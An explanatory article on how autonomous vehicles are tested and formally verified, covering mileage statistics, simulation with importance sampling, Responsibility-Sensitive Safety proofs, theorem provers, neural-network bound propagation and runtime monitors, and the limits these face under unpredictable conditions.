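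Now suppose the surprises come from 1,000 kinds of situation, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The fleet still meets one surprise every 100,000 miles, but the same test will reveal only about 95 of the kinds. Fixing those 95 lowers the frequency of surprises by less than 10%, to about one every 110,000 miles. This second pattern is a heavy tail, in which situations that are each negligible make up a large part of the total.

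Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare situations in real driving is, and it also depends on the car. Software that slows down for any object it can't identify doesn't need to be trained separately on each Halloween costume, so one general behaviour can deal with many rare situations. But that behaviour can also be wrong in a specific case. For example, it is sensible to stop and then drive carefully around a broken-down lorry, but illegal to do the same with a school bus that has its stop arm out.

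Liu and colleagues conclude that testers should not concentrate on edge cases alone, because over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happen with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They cite *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), but that article does not contain this figure. Its closest findings are that about 5% of the crashes happened in work zones or near earlier incidents, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both from 100% gives about 93%, which may be how the claim arose.

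The data are weak evidence that most crashes happen in ordinary conditions. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems that a human supervises, and 11% happened in rain, which the subtraction counts as ordinary. The share of crashes in unusual conditions also doesn't measure how dangerous those conditions are per mile. If they make up 1% of driving and 10% of crashes, they are about 11 times as dangerous as ordinary ones. Abdel-Aty and Ding found that only 1.3% of human drivers' crashes happened in disrupted places, against the 5% for automated vehicles. The two groups drive on different roads, but this gives little reason to think that unusual conditions are harmless. Most crashes probably do happen in ordinary conditions, which means that testers can't assume routine driving is safe.

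### Driving has no usable measure of coverage

Programmers decide when to stop testing partly by measuring coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that the tests have exercised. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that driving has no equally rigorous measure. Such a measure would have to account for road layouts, traffic patterns and how everyone on the road moves over time.

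The number of combinations to test grows very fast as parameters are added. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) varied five parameters of a pedestrian or cyclist crossing: the car's speed (7 values), the other person's speed (5), the angle (8), the distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). They ran just over 1,000 simulated scenarios and reported 100% coverage because each value had appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen scenarios could have achieved the same coverage. There are 15,120 possible combinations, so 1,000 scenarios can include only about 7% of them. Adding a second pedestrian, whose speed, angle, distance and time of appearance vary in the same way, raises the total to nearly 33 million.

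Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they class as critical. That figure is more informative, provided they knew in advance which combinations were critical. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* why this is difficult to know. An obstacle may create a hazard only when other obstacles are in particular places, so testing each factor by itself would miss the hazard.

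Testers could live with gaps if each passed test also vouched for similar situations. Li and colleagues argue that this requires two properties, which they call rationality and determinacy. A rational autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier ones of the same kind. An irrational one might wait for an approaching car that is very close, yet pull out in front of one farther away and misjudge the gap. A determinate autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from its start can also complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots, and most lacked these properties. (Formal verification can sometimes establish what a neural network does between two tested inputs.)

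A scenario test can also give the wrong result. If another vehicle cuts in so late that no car could brake in time, the tester may reject a good autopilot. If the car reaches a green light without needing to change speed, even a reckless autopilot will pass.

Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees, and they recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. Their objection applies more strongly to hand-picked scenarios than to fleet records. Researchers can estimate a crash rate from a representative sample of driving without covering every situation, just as pollsters can measure opinion accurately without interviewing everyone. However, it is difficult to get a sample that is both representative and large enough.

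In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Sifakis asks for a failure rate of about one per 100 million hours of safety-critical operation, which he considers impossible with today's AI components. Butler and Finelli's target was ten times stricter, but even to demonstrate Sifakis's, a car averaging 25 mph would have to drive 7.5 billion miles without a failure.

### Does gradual deployment help?

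A company that can't drive enough miles in advance could release a few cars at a time, using a clean record at each stage to justify the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that this bootstrapping won't give developers the confidence they hope for, and that it is unsafe to find out whether a car is safe by driving it without a safety driver.

For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that T failure-free miles will be followed by another s failure-free miles is T/(T + s). Littlewood and Strigini's even odds are the case where s equals T. By the same formula, the chance of getting from one million miles to 275 million without a failure is 1 in 275.

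Taking smaller steps doesn't improve the overall odds, which are still 1 in 275. Each 10% increase in mileage has a 91% chance of passing without a failure, but the company needs many more such steps. The calculation also assumes that every stage has the same failure rate. Companies tend to begin in easy conditions, so a clean record on quiet suburban streets may be poor evidence of safety in the city centre that comes next.

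Gradual deployment limits the damage, since a fault that appears in 50 cars harms fewer people than one that appears in 5,000. Engineering evidence can also justify more confidence in the system's safety at the outset. Some developers argue that their system probably has no dangerous faults, and that each mile without an incident makes this more likely. Koopman also rejects this argument, and it is hard to believe that a learned driving system has no dangerous faults when it has needed two recalls in seven months.

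### Making dangerous events common in simulation

Scenario-based testing avoids most of the uneventful miles. Testers stage a cut-in, a pedestrian stepping out or an oncoming car in the wrong lane, and vary the speeds and distances. Hodge and colleagues automate the search for scenarios with language models. One model generates a scenario, a second critiques it, and simulator results determine whether the search moves to similar cases or new ones. The researchers report finding more edge cases and hazards than with baseline methods.

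Testers can use importance sampling to estimate how often failures would happen on the road, which a list of failures doesn't show. They make dangerous events much more common in the simulator than in real traffic, then weight each crash to correct for this. The weight is the situation's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes, divided by the number of runs.

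Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of these cases. The tester runs 1,000 simulated trips and adds a dangerous cut-in to half of them.

| Type of trip | Natural share | Share in simulator | Weight of one crash | Crashes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a dangerous cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0 |

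The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash per 100,000 trips, which is the correct rate. In natural traffic, the tester would need about five million trips to see 50 crashes.

The saving depends on the tester guessing correctly where the danger lies. If the car crashes once on an ordinary trip, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate 200-fold. The method would still be right on average over many repetitions, but any single result could be far off. And if dangerous cut-ins really happen on one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many simulations the tester runs.

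### The Michigan tests

Liu and colleagues combine both approaches in a test that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. Their behavioural competency test resembles a driving exam with 14 skills. For each skill, they rank cases by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash, compared with what human drivers do. They exclude trivial cases and unavoidable crashes, which addresses one of Li and colleagues' complaints. The car fails a skill if it crashes even once.

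The driving intelligence test uses importance sampling. At each moment, the simulator identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash by multiplying how often human drivers make each manoeuvre by how likely that manoeuvre is to end in a collision. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent while the others drive normally. The weight of each trip is the product of the corrections for this changed frequency at each moment.

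*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software, in a simulation of the university's Mcity test track. The software passed 6 of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of test runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, in 71% with an oncoming vehicle drifting into its lane, and in 56% with a vehicle turning left across its path. The team chose a higher share of high-risk cases than normal driving would produce, so these percentages are not crash rates, but the situations are ordinary.

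In about 3,500 simulated laps of the track, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving a report. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals.

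The team also tested real cars on a track. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. This shows that the procedure is workable, but it is weak evidence that the Tesla is safe, since a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. Tesla has also changed its software since the test. The team's earlier paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes similar track tests.

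### How far to trust the simulator

Liu and colleagues call their crash estimate unbiased. Mathematically, this means the weights correct for the exaggerated danger. The method still estimates the crash rate in the simulator, and the result applies to real roads only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

Simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates are close partly because the team made simulated drivers sometimes overlook nearby vehicles, and adjusted how often they did so until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The comparison also covers only crashes between human drivers, so it is not evidence of how people behave around a driverless car that brakes oddly or waits too long.

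The simulator also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, bypassing the part of the software that interprets camera and lidar data. The estimated crash rate therefore includes crashes caused by bad decisions but not those caused by failing to see a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues name realistic sensor data and human behaviour as the two main gaps between their simulator and the road.

The competency test's confidence level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass slightly different ones. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested lacked a similar kind of consistency.

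These gaps matter less when a car does badly in the simulator. If the simulator exaggerated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, the software would still crash 100 times as often as human drivers. But if a car matched human drivers in the simulator and the simulator understated its crash rate tenfold, the car would actually crash ten times as often as they do. Simulator results are therefore much better evidence for rejecting a car than for approving one.

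Like a fleet record, a simulated crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. Liu and colleagues checked obedience to traffic law only at a traffic light, and suggest adding automatic detection of other violations. A car that drives past a simulated school bus without hitting a child will count as having driven safely until someone programs the school bus rule into such a detector.

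## What can be formally proved about an autonomous system?

While a test shows how a vehicle behaves in one situation, a proof covers every situation that fits a mathematical description, including those that nobody has tested.

A safety proof needs a model of the system, assumptions about its surroundings and a precisely stated property. The theorem is that if the system starts in a permitted state and the assumptions hold, the property holds at every later moment.

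### Stopping for the child

For the shuttle that passes a parked van at 40 km/h, the property to prove is that it stops before reaching a child who steps out 16 m ahead. In the model, the shuttle keeps its speed for at most 0.5 s while the software detects the child and the brakes engage, then brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. The assumptions are that the road is dry enough for this braking and that the child does not move towards the shuttle.

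During a delay of t seconds, the shuttle travels vt metres. At a deceleration b it then needs v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so braking adds v²/(2b). The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b)

At 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s, the shuttle travels 5.56 m during the delay and 10.29 m while braking. The total distance d is about 15.8 m, so the shuttle stops in time. A shorter delay or harder braking only reduces d, so this calculation covers infinitely many possible stops.

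The margin is only 16 cm. The proof fails above 40.2 km/h, so the developer also needs evidence that the speed limiter is accurate to within about half a percent.

### A safe following distance

The best-known formal model for road traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that no one can prove a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by other vehicles can't stop them from driving into it, and it can avoid being surrounded only by staying off the road. They therefore aim for a weaker property, that the car never causes an accident.

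RSS defines "cause" by turning the legal duty of care into formulas. This duty requires drivers to take reasonable care, which includes making some assumptions about how badly others might behave. RSS has rules for following, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. The rule for following is the simplest and shows how the proofs work.

Suppose that the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as it has guaranteed to. The safe gap is the distance that the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance that the front car needs:

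gap = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The table shows the calculation for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

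| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during its response time | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 m |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Safe gap | | 43.2 m |

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision, which it does by requiring B to be larger than b. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is always slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

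This condition is easy to overlook when someone changes the numbers. For example, with no response delay, a rear car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² and a front car at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² both need 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car is faster at first and would need a gap of more than 8 m to avoid a collision before the cars stop.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² for half a second and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The definition of a safe gap rules out a collision during this response. If the car has stopped, it must wait for a safe gap before moving off. In both cases the car has a safe gap when it resumes normal driving, so the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes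 unsafe.

When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. This works because RSS never requires the car to speed up. If it also required a car to accelerate when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, that rule could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

The theorem about following another car holds if the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and areas hidden from view, and conclude that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to the model.

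The theorem's usefulness depends on the values chosen for its parameters. A higher value of B makes the assumption about the front car safer but lengthens the gap. If the rear car must allow for a front car that stops instantly, the gap in the example grows from 43 m to 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what one road user may expect of another. Setting them requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which cannot be derived by proof.

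RSS also covers only planning. The researchers deal with sensing errors separately, by having independent sensor systems detect the same objects and checking them against roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving, so the complete argument still depends on test evidence. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". That is correct only in the RSS sense of "cause", and only if the car perceives the road correctly and brakes as modelled. Mobileye also expects such cars to be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human-driven cars, but the theorem does not support this forecast.

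### Proofs that a computer checks

People make mistakes in proofs. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error that Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe found in the original derivation of the RSS gap. A theorem prover reduces this risk because it accepts only steps that follow from fixed logical rules.

Many proofs about vehicles use the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It works on hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions, such as whether to brake, with continuous motion. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses it to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, then translates the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof.

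Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, used KeYmaera X on a controller that must stop a car before a critical position, such as a stop line. They split the software into a planner, which can be any algorithm, and a much simpler safety controller. The planner requests an acceleration. The safety controller passes on the request only if the car could spend one control cycle at the maximum acceleration the planner may request and still stop in time. Otherwise, it brakes as hard as it can.

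Their proof uses a loop invariant, which is a statement that remains true however often the control cycle repeats. Here the invariant is that full braking would still stop the car before the critical position. The prover has to establish that

- the invariant is true at the start
- one cycle never makes it false
- it implies the safety property.

The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the developer can replace the planner without redoing the proof. The braking and acceleration limits are also symbols rather than fixed numbers, so one proof covers infinitely many designs. But the theorem assumes that new critical positions in the surroundings never appear closer than the car's stopping distance.

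The shuttle's proof fails under the same condition. If the shuttle may still be accelerating at 1 m/s² during the half-second delay, its stopping distance rises to 16.9 m. To restore the proof, the developer would have to lower the speed beside the van to 38.6 km/h or forbid acceleration there.

Selvaraj and colleagues also tried a less cautious controller, which uses the acceleration the planner has requested instead of the maximum. Their first formula for it was wrong. For example, a car might be moving at 2 m/s, with a control cycle of one second, when the planner requests gentle braking at 3 m/s². If full braking is 8 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 0.56 m, but the car needs 0.67 m to stop with gentle braking. The formula's distance is too short because the car would stop before the cycle ended, and the formula treats it as if it then rolled backwards. With the stop line 0.6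 m away, the controller would approve the request and the car would cross the line.

KeYmaera X exposes this error if the model includes every moment within a cycle, but the wrong formula passes if the engineer checks the car's position only at the end of each cycle. Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, warns that subtle modelling errors like this can lead engineers to prove a faulty design safe, and proposes ways to find them. People still have to check the model, because a theorem prover, though very reliable, checks only the reasoning.

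### Collision avoidance in aircraft

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises the pilot to change or maintain the rate of climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

The system picks its advice from a table of scores, which its developers computed in advance by assigning a heavy penalty to near collisions and a light one to each alert. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, far too many for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will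 avoid a near collision. They proved these regions correct in KeYmaera X and then compared them with the table.

Suppose that two aircraft fly head-on at the same height, closing at 800 knots, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. The theorem assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more. If that pilot's aircraft stays level for the full five seconds, it needs another 5.6 s to gain 100 ft. In the total 10.6 s, the two aircraft come about 14,200 ft closer. With the 500 ft margin added, the advice is safe only if they start at least 2.4 nautical miles apart.

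This approach can confirm advice and find faults in it. Jeannin and colleagues found cases where the version of ACAS X at the time gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. The aircraft would not always collide in such cases, because the system can correct itself with later advice, and the team extended the theorem to allow for that. But the proof covers only advice that falls within a safe region, so it does not prove that ACAS X as a whole is safe.

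Developers keep changing their systems, and repeating a proof each time takes a lot of work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry a proof over to a changed system, using the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X as an example. The original theorem defines the safe region by a condition that must hold at every future moment. An explicit formula can describe the same region, and the safety proof for the version with the formula follows easily from the original proof. This is an advantage over road mileage, which loses an uncertain amount of its value as evidence with every software update.

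The 2016 theorem assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant course and speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that, from the right starting conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whatever the second does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. RSS needs its limit on the front car's braking for a similar reason.

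### Putting bounds on a neural network

The controllers in these proofs follow explicit rules. A neural network instead consists of thousands of learned numbers, and no one can read a rule from them. But engineers can calculate limits on its outputs.

Most such networks contain ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the output cannot leave. For example, suppose a network has one input s between 0 and 1. One neuron outputs max(0, 2s − 1), another outputs max(0, 1 − 2s), and the network adds the two. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. This bound is correct but loose, since the two outputs are never positive together and the true maximum is 1.

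CROWN, a widely used algorithm, obtains tighter bounds by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. The first neuron never exceeds s and the second never exceeds 1 − s, so their sum never exceeds 1. In larger networks, the calculated range can still be wider than the true one, but never narrower. If the calculated range stays within the safe limit, the network is safe for all those inputs. If it doesn't, the network may be unsafe or the calculated range may be too wide.

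### Steering in fog that nobody drove through

In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher apply this method to steering. They trained four networks in the CARLA driving simulator to steer a car from camera images at a constant 20 mph. Two networks drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions, and the other had also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

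The team rendered the same views of the road in clear conditions and in others, such as fog. They then blended each pair of images by a strength s, from 0 for clear to 1 for full fog. Verification research usually lets every pixel vary by a small amount instead, but a range wide enough to include night would also include images that no camera could produce. In the blend, only s is unknown, and CROWN can bound the steering for all values of s at once. To tighten the bounds, the team split the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded the steering for each piece separately.

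They also needed a limit on steering error. The car has 67 cm to spare on each side of its lane. From the car's behavior on the highway, they estimated that it leaves its lane if a steering error lasts about 1.85 s, so the largest tolerable error is 0.84 degrees. They certified a network if fog, night or low sun could not shift its steering by more than this on average over the route, even if the strength of the condition varied from place to place.

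| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

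The calculation agreed with the simulated drives in 10 of these 12 cases. The agreement in all six highway cases is weaker evidence because the team had fitted the 1.85 s value to the highway drives, although a range of nearby values gives the same verdicts. The team reused the value unchanged for the arterial, where the calculation agreed with the simulation in four of six cases.

In the two remaining cases, the network kept the vehicle in its lane but was not certified. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of fog and darkness, varying from point to point along the road, that do push the average steering beyond the limit, so the failures were not due to loose bounds. No simulated drive could produce such patterns, and real fog, though patchy, is unlikely to push the steering the same way at every point.

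The study's main claim is that the worst conditions can lie between the tested ones. For the clear-trained network on the arterial, full-strength fog shifted the steering by only 69% of the tolerance, but fog at 41% strength shifted it by 101%. Low sun shifted it by 37% at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. A bound calculated only at full strength would have certified the network in both conditions.

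Ghalan and colleagues say that this explains why the network left its lane. But the network left its lane in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated shift was within the tolerance, so their criterion did not detect the problem. One likely reason is that averaging over a whole lap lets an error to the left in one bend cancel an error to the right in another, although a steady error can take the car out of its lane in two seconds. The team has not yet tested the network in the simulator at the intermediate strengths.

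Bound propagation has a smaller advantage over testing than they suggest when they point out that trying ten strengths at each of 133 points on the arterial would take 10¹³³ combinations. Because the criterion is an average, the worst combination is the worst strength at each point, and a tester could look for those with 1,330 images. The real advantage of bound propagation is that it also covers the strengths between those ten.

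A certificate in this study means that the disturbance adds little steering error compared with clear conditions. It doesn't guarantee that the car stays well inside its lane. On the arterial, the network certified for low sun used up all the room it had in that condition, but strayed less in fog and at night, for which it had no certificate. A blend of clear and foggy images may also differ from real thin fog. The team tried a physical fog model that looked realistic, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog.

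### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the arterial ones had 50,944 and 101,888. Each bound took a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor. Current tools can therefore handle about 100,000 neurons when only one quantity varies in each image, though this isn't a firm limit. Depth also adds difficulty. Among networks with the same number of neurons, Ghalan and colleagues got bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider from deeper ones.

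Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, where every team uses the same file formats and equally expensive hardware. The 2025 competition had eight teams, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Even if larger networks could be verified, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down a short rule for what a pedestrian, for example, looks like in an image. Without such a rule, there is no property to verify. The steering study avoided this problem by comparing each network's output with the same network's output in clear conditions.

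### Checking each manoeuvre while driving

A proof made in advance must cover every situation the car might meet. If the car instead checks each planned manoeuvre just before carrying it out, it needs a proof only for its current situation. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff chose this approach, called online verification, because even if similar traffic situations were grouped, there would be too many to verify beforehand.

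The method relies on reachability analysis, which calculates every place another road user could occupy at each future moment. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It will be between 6 m and 11.5 m further on after one second, and between 6 m and 26 m further on after two. A planned manoeuvre passes the check if the automated car's path never overlaps these areas. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated the approach in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

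The areas grow so quickly that a car could rarely prove a long journey safe, but it doesn't need to as long as it always has a verified way to stop. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety layer that checks each intended path and keeps a fallback manoeuvre ready. If the next plan fails the check, the car carries out the already verified fallback. This is the same idea as the loop invariant, except that the car renews the proof as it drives.

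One property that can be proved for an autonomous car is "legal safety", meaning the car causes no accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. The guarantee covers every manoeuvre those rules allow, so the car doesn't have to guess which is most likely. It doesn't apply when another driver breaks the rules, for example by running a red light.

The researchers tested the method on urban situations recorded in real traffic. According to the abstract reprinted by the news site Inverse, the car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored other road users. Using such a planner made this a demanding test of the safety layer. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020), co-author Matthias Althoff says that simulations showed no loss of driving performance and that the car stopped safely in emergencies. These results are good evidence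 that the calculations work in realistic traffic, but weaker evidence about how a car would perform on the road, where the calculations depend on the accuracy of the positions and speeds that its sensors supply.

### Making perception easier to check

Jackson and colleagues at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and the Federal University of Minas Gerais try to reduce this dependence on perception using a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system and can override it. They want the monitor to be simple enough for a proof and to catch real dangers without braking for harmless things such as snowflakes. A monitor that interprets the sensor data itself needs complex software to distinguish real dangers from harmless things, and that software is too hard to verify.

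Certified control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The main software proposes an action and sends a monitor a certificate containing the sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the main software can choose which readings to include but can't invent any. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action.

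In the main example, the car wants to continue along its lane in snow. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from solid objects. The main software removes the points that it takes for snow and submits the rest. The monitor then checks that

- every remaining point is at least a stopping distance away
- the points span the whole width and height of the lane
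- no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

A laser beam that reaches a distant point has met nothing on the way. If all the beams reach past the stopping distance, no object taller and wider than the gaps between them can be within that distance. If the software misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and deletes its points, it leaves a hole in the beam coverage, and the system can no longer certify that the area is clear of such objects.

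The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks correctly. They also used an automated solver to confirm that the checks imply the safety property for sets of up to 100 lidar points. The monitor has 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, which makes the comparison a little generous to the monitor, but part of the monitor's purpose is to avoid the need to prove such libraries correct. For a larger program, the operating system kernel seL4, verifying about 10,000 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

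The team tested a one-tenth-scale model race car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti and stopped it when the main software wrongly filtered out the cables. These trials show that the idea can work, but they don't measure how often a full-size car would brake needlessly in a real snowstorm. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall but very thin object can fit between the beams. A fault in the main software can also produce a bad certificate and stop the car on a clear road.

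On the shuttle, such a monitor could confirm at every moment that the lane is clear for the next 15.8 m. A child who had not yet stepped out from behind the van would not affect the certificate, because she would be outside the lane and no laser beam would reach her.

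## Why are formal guarantees hard under unpredictable conditions?

The shuttle's proof applies only when the road is dry enough for the shuttle to brake at 6 m/s². If rain on a worn surface cuts this to 3 m/s², a shuttle moving at 40 km/h still travels 5.6 m before the brakes engage, but it then needs 20.6 m to brake. Its stopping distance rises from 15.8 m to 26.1 m. If a child steps out 16 m ahead, the shuttle hits her at about 28 km/h.

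The theorem is still true, but it describes what happens on a dry road, so it doesn't apply on this one. Nothing in the mathematics shows whether the road is dry, and the shuttle's certificate is the same when it passes the van as it was the day before.

Verification shows that a system meets its requirements, and validation shows that meeting them would make it safe in its real surroundings. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot. In their view, assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a system.

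A vehicle with a valid safety proof can still be unsafe if the specification leaves something out, its surroundings go beyond the model's limits, its sensors give inaccurate information, or the vehicle itself differs from its model.

### What the specification leaves out

A formal specification replaces a word such as "safe" with a condition that a computer can check. RSS, Mobileye's formal model of careful driving, requires a car to be able to stay outside a 50 cm radius around a pedestrian. But whether this protects people depends on what the model counts as part of the pedestrian. A parent pushing a pram has a baby about a metre in front of them. If the model includes only the parent, the car can stay outside the radius and still hit the pram.

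A rule against collisions would also have allowed Waymo's illegal passes of school buses in Austin, since none of those up to January 2026 involved a collision.

Sometimes the formula itself doesn't express what its designers meant. For instance, the RSS gap formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop if the rear car has better brakes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) therefore adds a check on the gap when both cars are moving at the same speed, which is when they are closest.

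Broader terms are harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that "harm" is vague, because people disagree about whether someone has suffered it. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but it may stop indicating harm once a system optimises for it. For example, hard braking usually accompanies danger, so an engineer might require it to be rare. A planner could meet that requirement by braking gently when it should brake hard.

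Safety is easier to define for a car than for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, engineers can define safety for the whole vehicle even if they can't define correct object detection. The shuttle can keep its distance from every solid object without a formal definition of a child, but it may need to recognise a child to predict that she might run.

### When people and roads break the assumptions

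Every proof about traffic assumes limits on what other people will do. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a paper on the logic behind RSS, states that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h, the safe gap was 43.2 m on the assumption that the front car would never brake harder than 8 m/s². Most vehicles can't brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², or 1 g, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit is universal, since owners can fit better brakes and tyres. A front car that brakes at 1 g stops in 4.6 m less than the proof allows for. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 22 km/h even though it obeyed the rule exactly.

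The shuttle's proof is even more fragile. It assumes that the child doesn't move towards the shuttle, and it leaves a margin of only 16 cm, so one step closer is enough to cause a collision.

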